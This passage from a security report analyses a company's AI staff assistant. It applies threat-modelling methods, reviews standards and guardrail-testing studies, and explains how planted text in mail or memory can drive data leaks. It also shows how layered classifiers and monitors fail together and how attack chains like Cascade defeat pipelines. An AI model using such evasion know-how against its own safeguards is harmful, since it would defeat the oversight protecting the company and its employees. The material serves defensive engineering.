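The rows differ more than the columns because all the sources mix in one prompt. A rule at an exit therefore protects against every source, including those the company connects later. A better classifier for mail would improve only the mail column, so the company has a reason to repair the exits first.

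### STRIDE, applied to interactions

Microsoft's STRIDE method helps reviewers list threats by type. The name is made up of the initials of its six categories. Reviewers can apply it to each component or to each interaction between components, and interactions suit a review of junctions. For the interaction between the dialogue model and the mail tool, the categories suggest these threats:

| Category | Threat in the staff assistant |
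|---|---|
| Spoofing | Planted text causes a request that the tool attributes to the employee |
| Tampering | The recipient changes after the employee has approved the mail |
| Repudiation | The log names only the employee, so nobody can show whether she or planted text caused the mail |
| Information disclosure | The mail goes to a group with an outside member |
| Denial of service | Generated mail uses up the employee's daily sending limit |
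| Elevation of privilege | Norden sends mail from the company's account through the assistant |

The diagram has 22 arrows, counting two-way arrows twice, so a full review could cover up to 132 combinations of arrow and category. Examining only the ten arrows that cross a vertical line would reduce this to 60, but it would leave out memory, which can hold text that crossed the line weeks ago.

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. They found no significant difference between the component and interaction versions in the share of correct threats or in correct threats per unit of time, but they could not show that the versions were equivalent. The interaction teams did slightly better, although Microsoft's documentation treats that version as harder. Both groups found fewer threats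 of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of other types. This is a concern for assistants because a confused deputy is a form of elevation of privilege, and a log that does not distinguish the employee's requests from planted ones creates a repudiation problem.

A long list of threats is not necessarily useful. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, the STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 lacked an attack scenario or a specific weakness. A team using eSTRIDE, a variant meant to produce fewer threats, documented 13, all with enough detail. The STRIDE team produced three usable threats an hour and the eSTRIDE team produced 2.6. With so few people involved, the differences may come from the teams rather than the methods.

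Reviewers also have to decide which of the threats on their list are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) plans an experiment on whether these two aids help, and notes that earlier studies had not examined how to support people in this decision. The case for drawing the diagram so far rests more on practical experience than on evidence from controlled studies.

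STRIDE would probably lead a careful reviewer to the group address and the logs. It helps less with attacks that combine several small weaknesses, because the reviewer considers one interaction at a time.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into the conditions that would achieve it. Some conditions must all hold, while others are alternatives. For Norden to learn the price limit through planted text, three conditions must hold:

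- The text reaches the prompt, through mail, a pre-filled link or stored memory.
- The price limit is in the prompt, or the assistant can fetch it.
- The limit leaves through a group mail, an error message, a link in a saved file, or an outside mail that the employee approves by mistake.

There are 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 combinations. If the company repairs the group address, nine remain. To block the attack completely, it must close all three ways in, close all four ways out, or remove the assistant's access to the price limit. A list of separate threats doesn't show this, so a company working through one in order might fix one way in and one way out and still leave six combinations open.

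Banerjee and colleagues argue that combining attacks can reduce the access an attacker needs at the start. In one of their examples, a hostile prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to certain memory cells, and the disturbance changes model weights stored in neighbouring cells. Different specialists study each step, so a review that assigned each layer to a separate team could miss the combined attack.

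The work grows with the number of goals, since each needs its own tree, and reviewers can include only the branches they think of. Because the tree above covers only attacks, it also leaves out the case where an employee accidentally sends the comparison to the renewal group with no planted text involved, which causes the same loss.

### STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents. Analysts list the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and model who or what controls each part of the system. They then identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen. STPA-Sec adds attackers to the possible causes. According to *SAMD* (2026), analysts have used it on autonomous vehicles and medical devices.

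*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to the participants reveals what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and mail tools work correctly.

To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. From this loss they derive a requirement about what a notification may include. They then turn the requirement into a rule that a mail must exclude data private to its recipient, which software outside the agent can check. Another rule requires the agent to notify every participant immediately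 after it changes an event. Their scheme can block an action, require it, allow it without approval or ask the user.

The researchers tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using a program that examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. The result holds only for the model and the lengths examined, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

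*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist of six ways a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the staff assistant, it suggests these cases:

- Absent: the classifier wrongly flags Norden's renewal notice, the assistant leaves it out, and the contract renews.
- Incorrect: the assistant sends the price comparison to the group that includes Norden.
- Mistimed: it reminds the employee of the deadline a day late.
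- In the wrong order: it sends a mail before the output classifier has returned a label.
- Prolonged: it keeps using supplier contracts after the employee has changed jobs.
- Stopped early: an administrator deletes a hostile mail from the index but not from memory.

The missed deadline is the clearest example of what the method adds. The company suffers one of the losses it listed, even though the classifier may be well within its specified false-alarm rate, nobody has attacked the system, and no data has leaked. A reviewer using STRIDE might record the blocked mail as denial of service without connecting it to the contract.

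Being this thorough takes a lot of time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At five minutes each, the scenarios alone would take nearly 27 hours to review.

Language models can do some of this work, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist. But an analysis tool that uses a language model needs a review too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and identified hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors.

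*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares two of these methods and CORAS, a graphical method of risk analysis. It finds that STPA-Sec has no threat model for discovering new causes, so analysts still need to study each component in detail. STRIDE gives them a systematic way to do this, though its ratings of likelihood and impact are subjective. The paper suggests using the threats from STRIDE as input to STPA-Sec. It covers a ship's control system, and no similar evidence shows which method finds the most faults in an AI assistant.

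A small team could reasonably start by applying STPA-Sec to its two or three worst losses, then apply STRIDE to the junctions between components involved in those losses. An attack tree is most useful when the team must decide which repairs to make first.

### Catalogues, requirements and control sets

Published security material can help reviewers find threats they have overlooked, but it cannot tell them how their own components fit together.

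MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a number, so two companies can confirm that they mean the same one. Bahmad, for example, labels indirect prompt injection AML.T0051.001. The catalogue is most useful for adding branches to an attack tree. MITRE keeps revising the catalogue, so a review should record which version it used.

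OWASP, a community that writes open security guidance, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models and released the current edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the new edition keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them. Improper output handling, which covers much of what went wrong in EchoLeak, fell to tenth. Bahmad's article from May cites it as LLM05, so a review that refers to a risk by number needs to give the edition too.

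OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents for the new ranking. That makes the order more credible as a general guide, but a company shouldn't use it to rank its own risks. The staff assistant, for example, has working controls against some high-ranked risks but none on its error messages, a fault that falls in the lowest-ranked category. OWASP also published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025.

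OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is more detailed. OWASP lists version 1.0, which has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, as the latest stable release and is preparing version 1.01. The requirements have three levels, and OWASP advises that most production systems meet at least the second. A reviewer can check each one, for example that an agent's identity credentials change on a defined schedule. Beard notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard also calls for screening tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they enter the model's context. This applies at least to tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software.

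Such requirements can fill the enforcement column of the contract table. The most useful ones for junctions mention both sides. For example, one from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires retrieval to enforce the source data's access controls for whoever makes the request. A company could test the staff assistant's search against this requirement and pass, but it would still have to write its own requirement for the log, which holds the same text after the search has finished.

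The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing control overlays for AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls produced by adapting a general baseline to a particular use. The baseline comes from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A company that already follows SP 800-53 could therefore add AI controls to its existing programme, and NIST says organisations may adopt only the suggestions that apply to them.

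NIST's control overlays for AI systems are not ready to use in this review. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for discussion that covers predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, but not assistants.

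On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the short name of its control overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". On that date, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed an assistant based on a language model as one of five planned use cases but offered no draft for it. Until NIST publishes a draft, a company that uses SP 800-53 has to select and adapt the controls for its assistant itself, and it can use the contract table as a list of the junctions that need them.

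## Testing the assembled system

A design review shows where outside text can go, but not how often the controls along the way will stop it. Component suppliers publish test results for their own products, but an integrator who multiplies these into a score for the whole system will usually overestimate its security.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the company tests three of the staff assistant's controls separately on the same set of attacks. The input classifier misses 10% of them, the dialogue model obeys 10%, and the output classifier misses 20%. If these failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

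0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the same multiplication to estimate what layers of protection are worth, and notes that the result needs correcting where independence fails.

Even 0.2% is a poor result against an attacker who can keep trying. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Independence means that an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other to get past the next. That is doubtful here. An instruction worded as an ordinary office request, as in EchoLeak, is harder for the input classifier to recognise and may also seem more legitimate to the dialogue model. Suppose the model obeys 60% of the attacks that the input classifier misses, and the output classifier misses 70% of the attacks that get past both. Then the share that succeeds is

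0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042

or 4.2%, which is 21 times as high, although each control's separate score is unchanged. An attacker now needs about 47 attempts instead of 1,000 for the same 86% chance of success.

Safety engineers often picture layered protection as slices of Swiss cheese. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Testing components separately measures how often each one fails, but not whether they all fail in the same cases.

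Scores from testing each component separately may not hold in the integrator's product. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardrail models using different prompt styles. ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google classifier, was 20.7 percentage points less accurate with a generic prompt than with its best one, while Qwen3Guard-8B was accurate with every style. An orchestrator that sends the same generic prompt to every classifier could therefore get much lower accuracy than a supplier reported.

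### How far language models' errors coincide

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls on AI agents miss the same cases. The controls were a set of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Each judge read an agent's proposed action, such as running a command, and decided whether to allow it. The test included 560 actions that the controls should have blocked.

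| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language-model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Yang expresses this as a number of equivalent independent controls:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

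where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 independent controls, and the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1. By the same formula, the three controls in the 4.2% example are worth about 1.5.

Using judges from different vendors made little difference to how much their misses overlapped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the other judges' misses overlapped with one another.

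A control's own accuracy poorly predicted how many more dangerous actions it would catch when added to other controls. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges, added another control and totalled the extra catches. The rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the groups had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but did not catch any more of the actions that the judges had missed.

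In those totals, "send this to a human" counts as a miss. If someone reviews such cases, the totals become 31 and 21, so the rules' advantage is much smaller. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if its referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The higher figure applies to an integrator who has no reviewers.

These results favour combining different kinds of control, but Yang tested whether rules and judges fail independently and could not establish that they do. His own project produced the rules and all three test collections, and nobody adapted attacks to the controls. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one collection, which covered cloud services the rules were not written for. On another team's collection, where every control missed most cases, the rules and judges overlapped more.

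Other evidence comes from tasks less like blocking attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

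In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nogueira and colleagues that voting among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

None of these figures can be used as a miss rate for classifiers. Two classifiers that both allow an attack necessarily give the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often both miss the same attack. Still, given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that a model from a different vendor will have different weaknesses.

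One reason safeguards miss the same attacks is that some attacks are harder to stop. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used 100 harmful requests to attack seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They also attacked the model repeatedly with no safeguards to see how often the same requests succeeded. No pair of safeguards failed on the same requests clearly more often than two attacks on the unprotected model succeeded on the same requests. How easily a request succeeded against the unprotected model accounted for about 71% of the average correlation between safeguards' failures, excluding pairs that included an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. Replacing one safeguard with another of a different design may therefore do little to stop the requests that succeed most easily.

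### False alarms accumulate too

When any control can block a request, false alarms accumulate as they do when a classifier checks a long text in pieces. In tests of 18 guardrail models on the *TRACE* (2026) benchmark, one of the better-balanced models, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Three controls with that false-alarm rate, failing independently, would block

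1 − (1 − 0.0911)³ ≈ 25%

of safe prompts. If all three flagged exactly the same prompts, they would block only 9.11%. An integrator would therefore like the controls' false alarms to coincide and their misses not to.

In security work, different models may share few false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when language models searched computer logs for signs of an attack, most false alarms were each raised by only one or two models. The paper suggests that using several models together could reduce false alarms. That would work if the system required a majority to agree, but false alarms would increase if any single model could block.

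Alotaibi and Ahmed found another problem that appeared only after assembly. When they tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, the system refused 60 of the prompts with at least one safeguard. With all seven in place, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. This happened because some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, which affects the other safeguards. The assembled system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another collection.

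### Models that are safe one by one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed early on that testing models separately can miss a danger. In one experiment, they tried to obtain working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write the programs but refused to include the flaw. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but could seldom complete the whole task. Together, the models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with at most about 3% for either alone.

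Claude received only the harmless part of each task in this experiment, so its safeguards did not fail. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge success, and all the models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the gap. Success generally rose as either model became more capable.

The attacker in that study was an outsider who combined separate models, but an integrator can create a similar combination inside a product, for example by sending difficult questions to a strong model and simple edits to a cheap one. Jones and colleagues therefore called for red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find faults) that covers combinations of models and continues after release.

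Later researchers have attacked whole pipelines. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards one stage at a time, and Luo and Han, who tested many combinations of attacks and defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed also directly compared separate tests with a test of the assembled system. With the guard model removed, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six remaining safeguards in separate attacks, and 57% succeeded when they attacked the six together.

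They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance could also explain some of it. An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated, so counting only requests that succeed in all six separate attacks treats every chance failure as protection. Each attack on the unprotected model succeeds for 74% of requests, but from their figures, two separate attacks would both succeed for only about 67%. Either explanation gives integrators a reason to test the assembled system by attacking it.

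### Attacking every entry point

The contract table from the design review gives the company a list of routes to test. For each route, testers can plant a harmless instruction at the entry point and check whether it has an effect at the exit. They should use the real orchestrator, because a simulated office such as AgentDojo cannot show whether the company's own mail tool recognises an outsider in an internal group.

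Testers can check for leaks by putting a secret, such as a made-up price limit, in only one test document. If the number turns up in an outside mailbox, a server's records or a log that support staff can open, the system has leaked it. Ordinary software can search for the number, but testers should also inspect unexpected outgoing requests in case the model has rewritten or encoded it.

This kind of evidence is better than asking another language model whether the attack succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their automated grader twice on the same responses, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels.

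Testers should send the same planted text through several entry points, such as the chat window and an email. If the assistant blocks the text only in the chat window, retrieved mail is probably bypassing a check. Testers should also measure how often each classifier changes its verdict on a question when passages from the company's own files are added.

Each test needs to be run more than once. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed when they repeated the same prompts, even with the model set to always choose the most probable word. With 18 routes, six configurations of the controls and 20 runs of each combination, the company would need 2,160 runs. Software can do most of this overnight, but people have to investigate the failures.

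### Removing one control at a time

To learn what a control contributes, testers can switch it off in a separate copy of the system and repeat the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for their main attack show why this is useful:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model only | 3% |
| All seven except the guard model | 57% |
| All seven | 2% |

The guard model provided most of the protection. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference when used alone, and some of them refused many harmless prompts. An integrator with these results might keep the guard model and remove several of the others.

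Testers need to run the system without any controls for comparison, because the number of requests a safeguard blocks does not measure how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 hostile prompts but prevented few successful attacks, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway.

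Removing controls one at a time can also mislead. If two controls stop the same 90 attacks out of 100, removing either one has no effect, so both seem useless, even though removing both lets all 90 through. Testing every combination of seven controls requires 128 configurations, so a company with limited time could test each control alone, the full system with each control removed in turn, and any pairs that seem to stop the same attacks.

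Switching a control off in the settings doesn't test what happens when it fails, so testers should also stop the classifier's service, delay its reply and return an empty verdict. These tests check whether the orchestrator fails open or closed as intended.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing versions, but it mainly tests whether the system stops attacks that the testers already know. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a filter that looks for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts that ended in nonsense characters but none of 100 prompts made from fluent sentences. A company that tested the filter with only the nonsense prompts would have missed this failure.

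An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on earlier results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack searched through combinations of ready-made sentences and got past the guard model 3% of the time. In a second attack, a language model read each response and rewrote its prompt. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, although it tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 in the main attack. The guard model had looked like the strongest control in the removal test, but it was also the most sensitive to the choice of attacker.

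The company should therefore use more than one method of attack and let the attackers target the whole system. Human testers can add knowledge that automated testers lack. For example, a purchasing employee may know that staff routinely approve a certain type of message without reading it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures come from sending two older models single messages designed to obtain harmful answers. They don't show how often planted instructions would succeed in the staff assistant, so the company has to measure that itself.

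### How Cascade searches for attack chains

Testers may also overlook attacks that combine faults from different specialities, such as a hostile prompt and a software bug. Banerjee and colleagues published Cascade in March 2026 to help find them. It takes three inputs:

- A description of the pipeline and its components.
- The attacker's goal, expressed as a breach of confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability or authorisation.
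- The attacker's capabilities, which may be those of a remote user, someone with privileged access to part of the system, or someone who can attack the hardware.

Cascade also includes a catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems. Banerjee and colleagues collected 100 research papers on attacks against AI models and 100 published flaws in AI software, and added hardware faults such as unwanted changes to memory. A language model uses the three inputs to search this catalogue.

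A search that uses a language model first proposes an abstract chain of attacks, such as disabling one component and then misleading another. It then selects specific weaknesses that fit the pipeline and tests them. When an attempt fails, the language model receives the result and tries an alternative. The search ends when a chain works or time runs out. An attacker can also gain capabilities during a chain, for example if a software flaw gives a remote user privileged access.

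The pipeline in the main case study has a guardrail, a dialogue model and a component that rewords the user's message. The attack first uses a software flaw to crash the rewording component. The pipeline treats that component as optional and continues without it. A memory fault then alters the guardrail's copy of the message, so the guardrail approves a different text from the one the dialogue model receives.

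Both steps exploit the connections between components. The pipeline fails open when the rewording component crashes, and its design relies on the guardrail and the dialogue model always processing the same text. Testing only with hostile prompts would probably miss both problems.

Cascade is a proof of concept, and its reported success rates of 57% to 77% are partly calculated. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often altered input misled the guardrail and how often a hostile prompt worked on the dialogue model. They took the probability of causing the memory fault from other papers. The lowest figure is

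0.973 × 0.72 × 0.82 ≈ 0.57

Multiplying the rates assumes that the stages succeed independently, as does the simple estimate for layered controls. If their successes are related, the same three rates could give a combined success rate anywhere from 51% to 72%. The attacker must also run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail and know how the pipeline works, which few of Norden's staff could do.

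Cascade can combine only weaknesses that are in its catalogue or that its language model can propose, and a chain may exist even if the search runs out of time before finding one. An integrator could still use the method by giving testers a goal, a realistic set of capabilities and a current list of software flaws, along with the attacks on the model.

### Retesting when a component changes

Test results apply to particular component versions, and a supplier may change the version without telling the integrator. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of judgments, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call.

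The switch happened much more often in some test collections than in others, so anyone comparing results across them could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between topics. Yang does not claim to know why it happened.

Even a normal upgrade can considerably change how a control behaves. Yang collected three sets of judgments from versions of Claude Sonnet. In the figures below, a referral to a human counts as a catch.

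| Version | Dangerous actions missed, out of 560 | Harmless actions flagged, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, requested by exact version | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 4.6, earlier collection | 38 | 6 |

If a company replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as a judge, it might receive fewer complaints about blocked work while missing more dangerous actions. The two rows for Sonnet 4.6 also differ greatly, probably because Yang supplied the cases in different ways. A change to the orchestrator's prompt or batching can therefore justify a retest even when the model stays the same.

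The integrator should request an exact version where the supplier allows it and log the version that answers each call. Testers can run a short, fixed set of attacks and harmless requests after every change, and reserve the full set of adaptive attacks for a new model, classifier, connector or type of action. They should compare results case by case, because a new version can fix ten old failures and introduce ten new ones without changing the total.

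### Watching for drift after release

The inputs can change even if every component stays the same. Employees may start using the assistant in another language, or attackers may adopt new wording. If the classifier becomes less accurate on the new inputs, it produces no error message, and the company usually has no correct labels to check it against.

One solution is to monitor the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores with a sample from before release, using the statistic

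D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose 95% of passages scored below 0.2 during the trial, but only 70% of the latest 100 did. Then D is at least 0.25, and the monitor would raise an alarm if its threshold were lower than that.

In Leong's tests, this method detected 86.8% of artificial changes in the input, after about 40 items on average. The new inputs were mostly harmful prompts and the reference inputs were harmless, so the change was easier to detect than many real ones. The result also does not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. If new attacks receive the same low scores as ordinary mail, D may hardly change while the classifier misses them all.

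Mixed traffic also made false alarms 5.4 times as common when Leong did not recalibrate the monitor on representative inputs. The staff assistant handles contracts, emails and casual questions, so it might need a separate reference sample for each. The company should also monitor how often each classifier returns a valid verdict. In Leong's tests, three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens.

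Testers can also compare two classifiers and investigate when they disagree. In one of Leong's tests, a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first. When the attacker knew about both, however, both classifiers gave low scores to 11 of 20 prompts. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but an attacker who can target both classifiers may avoid triggering it.

Scores from monitoring cannot replace tests with known answers. The company can regularly send harmless planted instructions through test accounts and check that the controls still stop them. It should change these instructions from time to time, because repeating the same ones shows only that the controls still stop those.

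### What a finite test can establish

The 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were too few to rule out occasional successful attacks, and small tests can miss occasional false alarms in the same way. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several classifiers raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts, but its 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 2.9%. At that rate, if the staff assistant received 20,000 harmless questions a day, 580 would be blocked.

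Testers need more attempts to detect attacks that rarely succeed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of attacks succeed, they need about 1,500 attempts with no successes. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks that the system will face, so 3,000 small variations on one email provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent attempts.

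Real attackers may also find a method that the testers never tried. When none of 300 attacks succeeded against all seven safeguards on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" instead of a zero success rate. A company's test report should likewise state the attack methods, the number of attempts and the component versions, so that someone can repeat the tests when a component changes.

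## How guidance and contracts divide controls between builders and integrators

A failed test of the assembled system does not show who should repair it, because each supplier may be able to prove that its own component meets its specification. A classifier's builder knows which texts it trained the classifier on, but not that the company's renewal group includes Norden's account manager. The company knows who belongs to its mail groups, but it cannot inspect the classifier's training data or the dialogue model's weights. The code that joins the classifier and the dialogue model may come from a third organisation, such as a gateway vendor, that has neither the builder's information nor the company's.

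Vendors, industry groups and standards bodies have published schemes for dividing this work. Most adapt the cloud computing idea of shared responsibility, in which the provider secures its data centres and customers control who can open their files.

### Five schemes and the roles they define

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has the simplest division. Google's *Risks* assigns each risk to the model creator (who trains or develops models), the model consumer (who builds products with them), or both, depending on who can apply the controls that reduce the risk. Google also lists who can implement each control. For example, creators and any consumers that store models can implement secure development tools.

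The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, divides responsibility more finely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) defines eight kinds of party and five layers, from business use down to model supply. The framework's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties may be "responsible", meaning that they do the work, or may support it. The CoSAI risk map, a related catalogue of risks and controls, uses seven parties, so a company that uses both documents has to match up the roles.

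Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* lists controls, with separate guidelines for each role. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counts 243 controls in the first version and explains that some belong to the model provider, some to the customer and some to several parties. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes version 1.1, which came out in June 2026 and has 13 controls for model security. One of the matrix's roles is the orchestrated service provider, which supplies the layer that integrates and governs models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) makes this provider responsible for controls against security, privacy and compliance risks. This provider is a natural choice to take responsibility for many of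 the faults that occur at the junctions between components.

Microsoft divides an AI product into platform, application and usage, and generally gives security duties to whoever performs the task, so the split depends on the type of service. A customer using a finished product such as Copilot manages how employees use it and secures their data. If the customer builds an application on Microsoft's AI platform, it must also secure the application, according to a Microsoft e-book. Microsoft's *AI security best practices* refers to a separate responsibility model for AI agents.

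The fifth scheme began as a voluntary UK code of practice. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a European standard on it, and Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK code would soon change to match that standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, each divided into provisions that usually name the parties they bind. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

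| Scheme | Roles | Likely roles of the company that built the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Model creator, model consumer | Model consumer |
| CoSAI framework | Eight, including model provider, application developer, data provider and user | Application developer, data provider and governing organisation |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Model provider, cloud provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, customer | Orchestrated service provider, application provider and customer |
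| Microsoft | AI provider, customer | Customer |
| ETSI standard | Developer, system operator, data custodian, end-user, affected entity | Developer, system operator and data custodian |

Extra roles help settle disputes only when different organisations hold them. In SAIF, a gateway vendor that uses models in its product would be a model consumer, like the company, so the scheme could not settle a dispute between them. The AI Controls Matrix can assign them different roles. But if the company writes its own orchestrator, it holds three of the matrix's five roles, and the extra roles mainly help it assign work among its own departments.

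### Where the schemes disagree

Suppose Norden's mail contains planted instructions and no classifier checks it. In CoSAI's general table, the model provider is accountable for content filtering, the deploying organisation carries it out, and the application developer only supports it. But in CoSAI's example of a planted prompt that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data, the application developer is accountable for the application's guardrails, input checks and limits on data access. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses.

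The two passages are consistent if "content filtering" means the general safety filters that come with a model and "guardrails" means the checks an application adds. During an incident, a supplier and a customer could still each quote the passage that suits them.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* assigns platform-level safety controls to the provider and places data sources and connectors in the application layer. The company itself would therefore have to connect Norden's mail to the filter. ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to check and clean inputs according to each party's access to those inputs. The ETSI rule is the most useful for the staff assistant because only the orchestrator holds the passages before they enter the prompt.

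The schemes also differ on who is responsible for retrieved text when a company builds on a managed platform. CoSAI's table for prompts marks this responsibility as "shared" between platform and customer. Microsoft's scheme leaves it with the customer, who chooses the data sources. Sharing the responsibility seems to conflict with CoSAI's own rule of one accountable party, and it does not help a company decide who should remove a hostile email from the index.

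CoSAI assigns responsibility for typed input to the customer in every type of service. This is reasonable for a question an employee wrote, but not for the pre-filled links in Reprompt and RovoBlast, which only the product's developer could have blocked. The table needs to distinguish text the user chose to send from other text in the chat window.

In CoSAI's framework, accountability also shifts as a system becomes more autonomous. The deploying organisation is accountable for actions that a person starts one by one, and the application developer is accountable for an agent that carries out plans a person has approved. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent software. A company that removes an approval step from its assistant may therefore need to renegotiate a contract.

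Despite these differences, the schemes agree that an integrator keeps some duties when it buys a component. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for "integration security", which is a sensible default for junctions between components that no contract mentions. The company is the application developer because it wrote the staff assistant's orchestrator. If it had bought a finished assistant, the vendor would have that role.

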